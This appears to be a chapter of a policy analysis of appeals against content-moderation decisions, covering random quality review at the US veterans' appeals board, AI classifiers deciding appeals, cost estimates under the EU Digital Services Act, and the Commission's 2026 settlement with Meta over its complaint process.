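The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from US veterans whom the government has refused benefits, usually for a disability. Its roughly 90 judges decided around 50,000 cases a year. A veteran who loses can go to a federal court, which often sends the case back to the Board for more work (a remand). In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2002 to 2016. For most of that time, the Board had staff attorneys check a random 5 to 10 per cent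 of draft decisions. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

Because decisions were selected for checking at random, the checked and unchecked ones should have differed only in whether they were checked. Checking had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed both groups of decisions at about the same rate, and the court found fault with both at about the same rate. The estimates were precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

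Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design. It was meant to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate by which others judged the Board, and each error its attorneys recorded lowered that rate. The Board told Congress that its accuracy was between 91 and 95 per cent, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). At that rate, the attorneys objected to at most about one draft in eleven, so judges would have issued most decisions unchanged even if they had accepted every objection. When veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court still sent back nearly three quarters of them.

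Veterans chose which decisions to appeal, so it doesn't follow that three quarters of all the passed decisions were wrong. A remand also doesn't always mean that the veteran deserved the benefit. The court often objects to how the Board explained its findings, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. But the attorneys had read the same decisions and found nothing to correct, so their standard must have been far more lenient than the court's.

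The Board was slow to learn from the remands. Its officials told GAO in 2023 that they had not fully analysed why the court sent back about 80 per cent of the cases that veterans appealed. By July 2025, the Board had begun recording whether judges said they would correct the errors that its attorneys found, and most said they would. GAO's recommendation to study the underlying causes was still open.

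The study gives reason to doubt that reviewing many cases will improve later decisions, especially where a company also uses the results to advertise its accuracy. It gives no reason to doubt that appeals help the people who win them, because the attorneys could only advise a judge, whereas a moderator who grants an appeal restores the post. A platform could test whether reviewing appeals improves later decisions by sending engineers a weekly report on reversals for a randomly chosen half of its policy areas, then comparing the precision of new removals in the two halves after six months.

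### Appeals decided by AI

If software decides appeals, its average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will decide them. Suppose a classifier checks a million harmless posts and wrongly removes 1,000, which makes it 99.9 per cent accurate on harmless posts. If all 1,000 users appeal and the same classifier decides, it will reject every appeal, because these are the posts it misclassifies.

A different model would do better, but how much better depends on how many errors it shares with the first. If it makes the same mistake in 600 of the 1,000 cases and judges 90 per cent of the rest correctly, it will restore 360 posts, an overturn rate of 36 per cent. A reviewer with the same 90 per cent accuracy and no shared errors would restore 900, an overturn rate of 90 per cent.

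Agarwal and colleagues suggest countering shared blind spots with a more varied group of evaluators, test cases written to provoke errors, and posts that nobody has used to tune the system. They expect these measures to reduce the problem without removing it. Buying the second model from another company would probably help with slurs, since commercial systems disagree widely about them. It would help less with Burmese if both companies had trained their models on very little of it.

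Published results do not settle how well AI review works on appeals. The Meta tests described earlier, in which language models made fewer errors than human reviewers, covered review requests in general, but the figure that matters for appeals is how often a model reverses a mistaken decision against a post. Results in individual cases are mixed. An automated check found the mistake in the No Kings suspension within about an hour, perhaps because it had information that the first system had not used. In the Gaza strike case, the automated appeal repeated the first decision.

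Platforms could fairly easily measure how often people disagree with a model's decisions on appeals. They would have reviewers judge a random sample of those appeals without seeing the model's verdict, then count the disagreements separately for each language.

The DSA bans purely automated decisions on complaints, but how much this protects users depends on what counts as human supervision. If TikTok had 100 people approving a model's recommendations on the 15.4 million complaints it received in the second half of 2025, and each worked 800 hours, they would have about 19 seconds per complaint. A person would have taken part in every decision, but could seldom do more than glance at the post. The rule also applies only to complaints, so a platform may still let software alone make the original removal.

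### What appeals cost and who pays

Platforms do not usually say how many people work on appeals, but the volume gives a rough idea. Users in the EU contested 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years. At two minutes per review, those appeals would have required 5.5 million hours of work, or about 1,700 full-time reviewers over the two years. At five minutes, they would have required about 4,300 reviewers. Either team would be large, but small for an industry of this size.

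The next table estimates the cost of correcting one wrongful removal. Two of the inputs are real: about 30 per cent of internal complaints in the EU succeeded, and Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52 per cent of the removals it reviewed. The rest are assumptions:

- A platform's reviewer costs €30 an hour and takes two minutes per post.
- A user's time is worth €15 an hour. An internal appeal takes five minutes, about as long as the form in the Reddit experiment, and an outside dispute takes an hour.
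- One in five successful internal appeals does not correct a mistake, for instance because the user supplied a missing document.
- An outside dispute costs €100 in fees and half an hour of the platform's staff time.

| How the mistake comes to light | Cases per correction | Fees and staff | Users' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | 4.2 | €4.20 | €5.20 | €9.40 |
| Outside dispute, if the platform obeys every ruling | 1.9 | €221 | €29 | €250 |
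| Outside dispute, if it obeys one ruling in four | 7.7 | €885 | €115 | €1,000 |
| Random check, if 10% of removals are wrongful | 10 | €10 | none | €10 |
| Random check, if 3% of removals are wrongful | 33 | €33 | none | €33 |

On these assumptions, internal appeals are the cheapest way for a platform to find its mistakes, partly because users look for them without pay. If users' time is counted as a cost, appeals cost about as much as random checks of a classifier that is wrong one time in ten. Random checks would be more expensive in practice, since a careful audit may need two or three people to judge each post. But they also find mistakes that nobody appealed and let the platform estimate the classifier's precision.

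Outside disputes cost far more, and the cost of each correction rises when platforms don't carry out the rulings. If they carried out only one ruling in twenty, each correction would cost €5,000. Platforms that don't comply probably disagree with the rulings or have no routine for handling them. Expense is unlikely to be the reason, because restoring a post takes almost no work. An outside ruling can still be worth its price if it exposes a mistake that affects thousands of other posts and the platform then looks for them.

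Fees do not seem to put much pressure on platforms either. If default decisions count as wins for the user, the 7,378 that the Centre issued in a year would have cost platforms about €740,000 at the assumed fee, with no independent review in return. Either finding the content would have cost more, or the sum was too small to matter to large companies.

A wrongful ban can lose a user much more money than anyone spends on reviewing the case. A shopkeeper who earns €100 a day through Instagram would lose €6,500 during the 65 days that an average dispute takes at the Centre. Spending an extra €20 on a careful internal review that restored the account in a day would save the shopkeeper about €6,400.

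Preventing a mistake is often cheaper still. If engineers could fix a recurring error for €50,000, the fix would pay for itself once it had prevented about 5,300 wrongful removals that users would otherwise have appealed internally. It would also help users who would never have appealed. 5,300 is a small number for a common error on a large platform, so a company that keeps granting the same appeals without looking for the cause is probably wasting money and its users' time.

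### The Commission's case against Meta's appeal process

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the DSA on 30 April 2024. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) announced the preliminary finding against Meta's appeal process described earlier. Meta faced a possible fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

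User complaints contributed to the investigation. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, passed on dozens of them, according to Slaughter and May. *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, from heise online, reports that Commission officials spoke of "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms and that one official said people whose Facebook pages Meta had blocked found it very hard to appeal.

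This part of the case ended on 30 November 2026 with commitments from Meta. The Commission made them legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint, and let them attach up to three files. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) notes that other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content.

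Meta had already let people who appealed hate speech removals explain what they meant by a post, so the change will probably matter most for other policies and for explanations that do not fit a menu of options. It should particularly help users whose posts depend on context, such as a joke between friends or a medical picture. It does not make the reviewer more independent or make Meta obey out-of-court rulings.

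Reading what users write also takes time. Facebook and Instagram received 15.3 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025. One extra minute on each would take 255,000 hours, the work of about 320 more full-time reviewers. Meta may give much of that reading to language models, which can handle long explanations in many languages but could also accept a user's invented excuse.

Meta will also make illegal content easier to report. The reporting tool will be two clicks away instead of 11 to 20, and users will be able to choose a category such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Meta will drop prompts that urged people to consult a lawyer first. More reports should reveal more missed violations, although some of the extra reports will be unfounded.

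The new text box could raise Meta's overturn rate starting in spring 2027, even if the software makes no more mistakes than before. Meta could keep its figures comparable over time by recording whether each reversal depended on something the user added.
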